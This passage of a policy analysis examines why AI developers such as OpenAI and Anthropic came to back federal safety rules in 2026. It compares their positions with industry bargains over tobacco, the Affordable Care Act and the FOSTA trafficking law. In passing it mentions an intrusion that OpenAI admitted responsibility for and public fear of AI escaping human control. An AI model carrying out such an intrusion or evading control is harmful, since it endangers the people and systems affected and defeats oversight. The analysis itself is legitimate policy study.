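- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before a developer could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft led by Representative Don Beyer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improved. Most of its provisions would not take effect for 18 months.

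The administration had also changed course without waiting for Congress. Two months after the administration praised self-policing, the White House's task force on advanced AI gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. This was the first federal deadline for outside audits.

### Why the positions changed

Lehane attributed OpenAI's change to risk, citing the capabilities of the company's newest model (Astra), early evidence that AI was accelerating research, and an essay in which its chief scientist had urged "extreme caution". OpenAI would probably have given this explanation whatever its motives, but the timing is consistent with it. The request came seven weeks after the company admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, and soon after the evidence about Astra.

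The threat of state regulation cannot by itself explain why OpenAI responded so differently in 2026 than in March 2025. States were already preparing AI laws in March 2025, and OpenAI responded then by asking for preemption and voluntary cooperation. In 2026, stricter state laws were on the way. Illinois had enacted SB 315 on July 6, Massachusetts was considering mandatory audits, and four more bills were on the California governor's desk.

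OpenAI may have changed its position because it concluded that it could get preemption only by accepting federal duties. The timing fits this explanation well. The day after Lehane's post, Gold reported that the senators' bill, which would have overridden some state laws, might appear within a week. Lehane also wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, while Republicans still controlled it. By early October, Gold (2026) was reporting in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress. If OpenAI expected Democrats to write a tougher law in 2027, it had good reason to want a law passed in 2026.

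However, Lehane did not ask for preemption. He urged states to keep legislating until Congress acted, and wrote that aligning their laws "does not mean freezing requirements in place". This differs in substance from OpenAI's 2025 submission, and is also a sensible way to negotiate with Democrats, who would have been suspicious of a company that asked for preemption first.

The December bills are a better test of whether OpenAI accepted federal duties mainly to get preemption, because none of them would block stronger state laws. If OpenAI endorses one, preemption probably was not its main reason. So far the only evidence for this is weak. That week Altman and Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", so OpenAI was still raising the subject after preemption became less likely. But this was another general call, and Hashim and colleagues quoted no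 developer's position on the three bills.

Companies also had reason to fear arbitrary decisions by the administration, but that fear is a poor explanation for the date of OpenAI's request. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, complained in June that the government's approval requirements "change constantly and are always a secret". *‘Baffling’* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for vetting models. A statute would at least give developers rules they could read. But the worst of the arbitrary treatment happened in June, and by September Altman was calling the administration's review of a forthcoming model productive.

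The export controls are a much better explanation for Anthropic, but only for one part of its position. Amodei proposed mandatory testing and a government power to block models about two weeks before the controls, so they cannot have caused that proposal. After the controls, Anthropic's draft bill changed who would use that power, giving it to a court alone.

Anthropic's response to the controls is some of the best evidence that a company can keep its position when it conflicts with its commercial interests. While the government was keeping two of its models off the market, Anthropic still accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models. It objected to the process, which it thought should be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A company that had supported the power only for appearances could have used the controls as a reason to withdraw its support.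 However, the controls were short-lived, and Anthropic was negotiating with the officials who had imposed them, so it also had reason to sound cooperative.

Public pressure was growing, with the midterm elections less than two months away. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. But OpenAI was already worried about its image in May, when Axios reported Lehane's fear that "bad politics" could crush AI companies. At the time, he proposed sharing the wealth from AI rather than accepting safety rules. By September the public's worries included AI escaping human control, which sharing the wealth would not prevent.

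All five companies faced the same voters, state legislatures and secretive White House, yet Meta proposed a voluntary accord three weeks after OpenAI asked for mandatory rules. These shared pressures probably do more to explain why most of the companies talked about safety in September than what each wanted done about it. OpenAI also faced its own pressures, since its model had caused the best-known incident and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into the company in the same week as Lehane's post. But Meta also has more to fear from release restrictions because it makes open-weight models, so comparing the companies cannot isolate the effect of the incidents.

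The timing best supports the view that OpenAI changed its position for two reasons: what it had learned about its own models made federal duties easier to accept, and a Senate bill that seemed about to advance gave it a reason to announce the change in early September. Astra, the investigation and the Senate bill all came within a few weeks, so the evidence cannot show how much each reason mattered. OpenAI could also change its position again. Axios' *Chris Lehane on OpenAI's policy strategy for new Trump era* (2025) described an earlier reversal, in which leading AI companies had gone from "begging for regulation" to promoting growth and competition with China.

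A disaster would put the companies under pressure they did not face in 2026. ABC News pointed out that Congress and the White House acted quickly in the 2008 financial crisis and when COVID-19 arrived. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Warner said. In 2026, developers could ask for mandatory rules knowing that Trump opposed them and that Congress was unlikely to pass any before the election. No developer had to decide whether to support a strict bill that was about to become law.

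## Industry bargains in tobacco, health care and online trafficking laws

At least some cigarette makers, drug companies and internet platforms have supported bills that would bind them and had a real chance of passing. Lawsuits and a congressional investigation later exposed some of these companies' private reasoning.

### Why companies endorse rules that bind them

A company may endorse a rule because it expects a worse one otherwise, or because it expects the rule to hurt its rivals more. An audit that costs $5 million a year hardly matters to a company with $5 billion in revenue, but it could put a startup with $10 million out of business. A company that sells nationwide may prefer one federal rule, even a fairly strict one, to many state rules. It may also want to look responsible, which helps it keep customers, recruit staff and get meetings with officials.

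These motives predict different behavior when circumstances change. A company that fears a worse rule will lose interest in a bill once that threat fades. A company that wants uniformity will stop supporting a bill that loses its preemption clause. One that wants to burden its rivals will object to exemptions for small firms. A company that cares mainly about its reputation will endorse a popular bill but may quietly work to weaken it.

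An endorsement is weak evidence of a company's support for a bill if the company could make it just as easily without meaning it. Stronger evidence is an action that an insincere company would be unwilling to take, such as funding an advertising campaign for the bill or publicly breaking with its own trade association. Even such an action shows only that the company wants this bill, not why it does or whether it would accept a stricter one.

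### An invented example

Suppose a federal bill would cost a firm 10 (the numbers in this example are invented). Without the bill, the firm must follow state laws that cost it 6, and if there is a crisis, Congress replaces those laws with a harsh one that costs 40. Suppose also that the bill passes only if the firm endorses it, and that once passed it prevents the harsh law.

If the probability of a crisis is p, the firm's expected cost without the bill is 6(1 − p) + 40p. Endorsing pays when

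10 < 6(1 − p) + 40p,

which simplifies to 10 < 6 + 34p. So p has to be more than 4/34, or about 12%. At 5%, going without the bill costs 7.7 on average, and the firm should oppose the bill or keep quiet. At 20%, it costs 12.8, and the firm should endorse. The firm does not have to think a crisis is likely, or care about its victims. A few alarming incidents, like those at AI companies in 2026, could turn it from an opponent into a supporter just by raising its estimate of p.

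The weakest assumption is that the bill would prevent the harsh law, since Congress can replace a law it has passed. If there is a 50% chance that Congress would pass the harsh law after a crisis anyway, the expected cost with the bill rises to 10 + 15p, and the firm should endorse only if p is above 21%. If Congress would certainly pass it, the firm should never endorse, because it would spend 10 instead of 6 until the crisis and gain nothing from the extra spending.

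If the crisis comes while the bill is still pending, the firm has more reason to want the bill, but Congress has less reason to pass it. A firm that had put p at 20% expected the bill to save it 2.8. Now that the alternative is the harsh law, the same bill would save it 30. But legislators had settled for the mild bill because they lacked the votes for anything stricter, and the crisis has given them those votes. The deal collapses even though the firm has kept its word. The firm can truthfully say that its position has not changed while it lobbies against the law that Congress now wants.

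The firm would also gain from a compromise that cost it 25, since that is less than 40. So a company's larger offer after a disaster is weak evidence that the disaster changed its values.

### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

In the 1990s, Philip Morris and other cigarette makers sued the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when it tried to regulate nicotine as a drug. Philip Morris began campaigning for FDA regulation in 2000, according to UCSF's *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005). Mark Berlind, a company lawyer, had recommended the change in a 1998 memo. Landman explains that Berlind saw regulation as a way to keep the status quo, in which adults could choose to accept the risks of smoking.

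*Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco* (McDaniel and Malone, 2005) found several other reasons for the company's position in internal documents that the industry had to release after litigation. According to the paper, the company's bad image was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale, and it hoped regulation would make it look legitimate and help it in court. It also wanted to set itself apart from other cigarette makers and divide the public health groups. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) added that even a perfect law would have benefited Philip Morris, because regulation tends to preserve the existing market and Philip Morris led it.

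Philip Morris negotiated mainly with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Talks broke down in October 2003. Philip Morris blamed a last-minute demand that the FDA be able to ban cigarettes, a claim that Myers, the campaign's president, called "completely false" (Myers (2003), in *Tobacco Bill Negotiations Failed Due to Loopholes Sought by Tobacco Industry*). They reached a deal by the following spring, although Roll Call (2004) reported that Myers and Berlind passed each other without speaking after the announcement. Both sides supported the resulting bill, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). The Senate attached it to a larger bill, but negotiators from the two chambers removed it in October. The Senate then passed it separately by voice vote, but it did not become law.

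Congress finally passed a version in June 2009. The FDA could now restrict advertising, set standards for tobacco products and order companies to reduce nicotine, but it could not eliminate nicotine, ban cigarettes or require a prescription for them. Products on the market by February 15, 2007, did not need FDA approval. The law required large graphic warnings and banned strawberry, chocolate and many other flavorings, but not menthol, which the FDA could restrict later.

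Congress let states restrict the sale and use of tobacco and gave them more freedom to regulate its marketing, but barred them from setting their own product standards, except for fire safety. Manufacturers and growers also got three nonvoting seats on the FDA's scientific advisory committee.

The bargain survived a large change in the balance of power. Glantz and colleagues pointed out that the two sides had agreed on the basic terms when Republicans seemed likely to dominate government for years. By 2009 Democrats held the White House and both chambers of Congress. Three weeks before the final vote, an appeals court unanimously upheld a ruling that Philip Morris and other companies had violated federal racketeering law. The bill's supporters did not use either development to demand better terms, or even to remove the industry's seats on the committee.

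Glantz and colleagues considered this a missed opportunity. They may be right, but nobody tried to pass the stronger bill, so it is hard to know whether it would have passed. Health groups had worked on the compromise for five years, and reopening one clause would have encouraged the industry and its allies to reopen others.

Philip Morris also kept its side of the bargain, at least until the law passed. The chief executive of its parent company, Altria, endorsed the bill in a letter that repeated "First Amendment reservations" about some of its limits on company speech. Cigarette companies later sued over the graphic warnings on free speech grounds, and an appeals court struck down the first set in 2012, according to *Support for pictorial health warning labels on cigarette packages*. The bargain with Philip Morris did not bind companies that had never endorsed the law, so it could not stop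 them from suing, and the health groups lost one of their main gains for years.

### The drug makers and the Affordable Care Act

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's expansion of health insurance, became law in March 2010. PhRMA, the drug industry's association, had made its deal with the White House in the summer of 2009. GaBI Online's *Squabbles continue over Obama health bill* quotes an industry lobbyist who told colleagues in May 2009, after bad publicity about the plan's cost, that it was "perfect timing to cut our deal". The industry used the administration's political trouble, the reverse of what happened to the internet companies in 2017.

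PhRMA offered its support for the health care bill and $80 billion in savings over ten years. In return, the White House would keep certain other cost controls out of the bill, according to Talking Points Memo's *Newly Released Emails Reveal Details Of Obama’s 2009 Deal With PhRMA*. ThinkAdvisor (2012) reported that the savings figure had fallen from $100 billion. The White House Counsel's Office later compared the deal with the final law in a binder that the Obama Presidential Library published as *HECC Health Reform* (2026).

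| Subject | 2009 deal | What became law |
|---|---|---|
| Industry's contribution | $80 billion over ten years | An estimated $84.8 billion |
| Gap in Medicare drug coverage, where patients paid full price | Discount of at least 50% or a rebate to Medicare | 50% discount on brand-name drugs from 2011 |
| Importing cheaper drugs | Reportedly, the White House would not support it | An amendment to allow it failed in the Senate |
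| Medicare negotiating drug prices | Reportedly ruled out | Congress removed the House's provision |
| Protection of biologic drugs from cheaper copies | Reportedly 12 years | 12 years |

The binder takes the last three terms of the deal from press reports, and one of them, 12 years' protection for biologics, is doubtful. On June 24, 2009, two senior officials wrote to Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, supporting seven years instead. Either the deal did not include the 12-year term, or the White House was publicly asking for something different from what it had privately accepted.

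House Republicans obtained the emails that revealed much of this through an investigation. They released them in 2012, an election year, and had an obvious interest in embarrassing Obama. Waxman and another Democrat replied that Congress had changed the $80 billion deal in the final legislation, according to The Washington Times (2012). The change was a 6% increase, based on the binder's figures, and the industry kept its protections against importation and price negotiation.

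PhRMA also paid for advertisements supporting the law. The committee's Republican majority said the emails confirmed that this decision "was linked to policy agreements", as quoted by 340B Employed, a website about a drug discount program. The spending showed that PhRMA valued the package, but not that it supported cost controls in general, because the law left out the ones it feared most.

The vote on importing drugs was the hardest test of the deal. In December 2009, senators voted 51 to 48 for an amendment that would have broken one of the industry's main terms, but it needed 60 votes to pass. The bill itself passed later that month with exactly 60 votes, so a hostile campaign by the drug makers could have defeated it by turning even one senator.

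No such deal binds a later Congress. In 2022 Congress gave Medicare the power to negotiate the prices of some drugs. By then the drug industry had gone twelve years without such negotiation, which may well have justified its concessions.

### The Internet Association and the trafficking bill

The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act began as a response to Backpage, a classified advertising site. Senate investigators found that Backpage had removed incriminating words from advertisements, including some for trafficked children, and then published the ads. Section 230, the liability shield for online platforms, had helped the site defeat victims' lawsuits. Senators introduced the bill in August 2017 to let such lawsuits go ahead.

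The Internet Association, which represented Google, Facebook and about 40 other companies, called the bill "overly broad" in its *Statement On The Introduction Of The Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act*. At a September hearing, its general counsel argued that under the bill's definition, a platform might be liable just for knowing that people used it to communicate (Slater, 2017, *Testimony of Abigail Slater*). She also warned that companies might stop looking for trafficking if looking could get them sued, and she objected to state enforcement. The day after the hearing, the Internet Association said it was ready to support a compromise.

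In November it issued its *Statement In Support Of The Bipartisan Compromise*, thanking the sponsors for "important changes". US Congress' *Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act* (2018) contains both the original and revised texts. The law that followed is US Congress' *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017* (2018), usually known as FOSTA.

| Subject | August 2017 bill | November 2017 compromise | April 2018 law |
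|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a platform liable | "Knowing conduct" that helps trafficking "by any means" | "Knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" trafficking | Same as the compromise |
| Section 230's protection for removing posts in good faith | Not expressly kept for trafficking cases | Kept | Kept |
| State enforcement | Prosecutions and civil cases under state law | Prosecutions under state law; civil suits by attorneys general in federal court | The same, plus prosecutions for promoting prostitution |
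| Past conduct | Victims' federal suits | Victims' federal suits and state prosecutions | The same, plus the added state prosecutions |
| New federal crime | None | None | Running a site with intent to promote prostitution; up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases |

The association got most of what Slater had asked for on knowledge and moderation, but less on state enforcement. It got nothing on past conduct, where the compromise went further than the original bill.

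Much of the pressure on the companies came from issues other than trafficking. Days before the association changed its position, Congress questioned Facebook, Google and Twitter about Russian interference in the 2016 election. At that hearing, Senator John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, also asked them to keep working on the trafficking bill, according to Brookings' *The politics of Section 230 reform*. Facebook broke with other companies to try to repair relations with both parties, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Reason (2018). The Hoover Institution's *Platform Justice* suggests that the association may also have seen that "the writing was on the wall". A company that expects a bill to pass gains little by opposing it and may still be able to improve its wording.

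Critics noticed that the law would place little burden on some of its supporters. Common Dreams (2018) pointed out that IBM and Oracle, both early backers, did not rely heavily on Section 230. Craigslist, a smaller platform, closed its personal ads two days after the Senate passed the bill because it could not risk a lawsuit that might threaten its other services. This fits the theory that large companies support rules that burden smaller ones, although there is no evidence that Facebook intended this effect.

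In December the Internet Association also endorsed the House's separate bill, as amended in committee, in its *Statement In Support Of Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex* (2017). The House then combined the two bills and passed the result by 388 to 25 in February. The combined bill kept the wording that the association had negotiated but added the House's new crime. According to Axios' *Sex-trafficking bill gains momentum despite Big Tech efforts* (2018), Facebook and IBM endorsed the combined bill, but the association did not endorse it outright. The Senate passed it in March with only two votes against. In its *Statement On The Senate Passage Of FOSTA*, the association did not endorse the law and promised to resist further attempts to weaken Section 230.

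Federal prosecutors had brought only one case under FOSTA's new crime by early 2021, partly because older laws already worked, according to GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021). They had seized Backpage days before the President signed FOSTA.

### When the bargains held

All three bargains ended in a law, so they cannot show how often such bargains fail. The tobacco compromise grew out of an earlier bargain that failed, a national settlement negotiated in 1997. The evidence about motives is also uneven, because courts forced the tobacco companies to release internal files, while accounts of Facebook's reasons depend largely on unnamed officials.

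The health care and trafficking cases suggest that a bargain is most likely to last while Congress still needs the industry. Obama's bill could not lose a single vote, and the drug makers' terms survived even when a majority of senators opposed one of them. The trafficking bill had more support than it needed, so the internet companies could improve its wording but could not stop the House from adding to it. An election had given the tobacco bill's supporters more power by 2009, so they probably needed Philip Morris less than they had in 2004. They still kept the old terms, though no sudden event had made the compromise look inadequate.

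Companies kept to a bargain when they had something to lose by leaving it. Philip Morris wanted a law that guaranteed cigarettes would stay legal, and the drug makers wanted to keep importation and price negotiation out of the health care law. The Internet Association already had its preferred wording by the time the House combined the online trafficking bills, so it would have gained little except goodwill by also endorsing the provision creating a new crime. Facebook apparently needed that goodwill more than the other members did.

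No disaster interrupted any of these negotiations, so none fully tests the invented example. The closest case is from the 1960s. In 1963, when the Surgeon General was about to report on smoking and health, a tobacco executive wrote that the industry saw itself in a "grave crisis". The report found that smoking caused lung cancer in men. In 1965 Congress required warning labels on cigarette packs, but it also stopped states and cities from regulating cigarette advertising, and the companies later used the labels to defend themselves in court. An industry with enough support in Congress can come out of a crisis with a law much closer to 10 than to 40.

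By contrast, the tobacco industry vehemently fought a ban on smoking on aircraft and lost. Congress banned smoking on flights of up to two hours in 1988, extended the ban to flights of up to six hours in 1989, and by 2000 had covered every flight to, from or within the United States. Cigarette makers had little to bargain with because airlines could enforce the ban without their help. Outside audits of AI models would need much more cooperation from developers, so they have a stronger bargaining position than cigarette makers had, even after a crisis.
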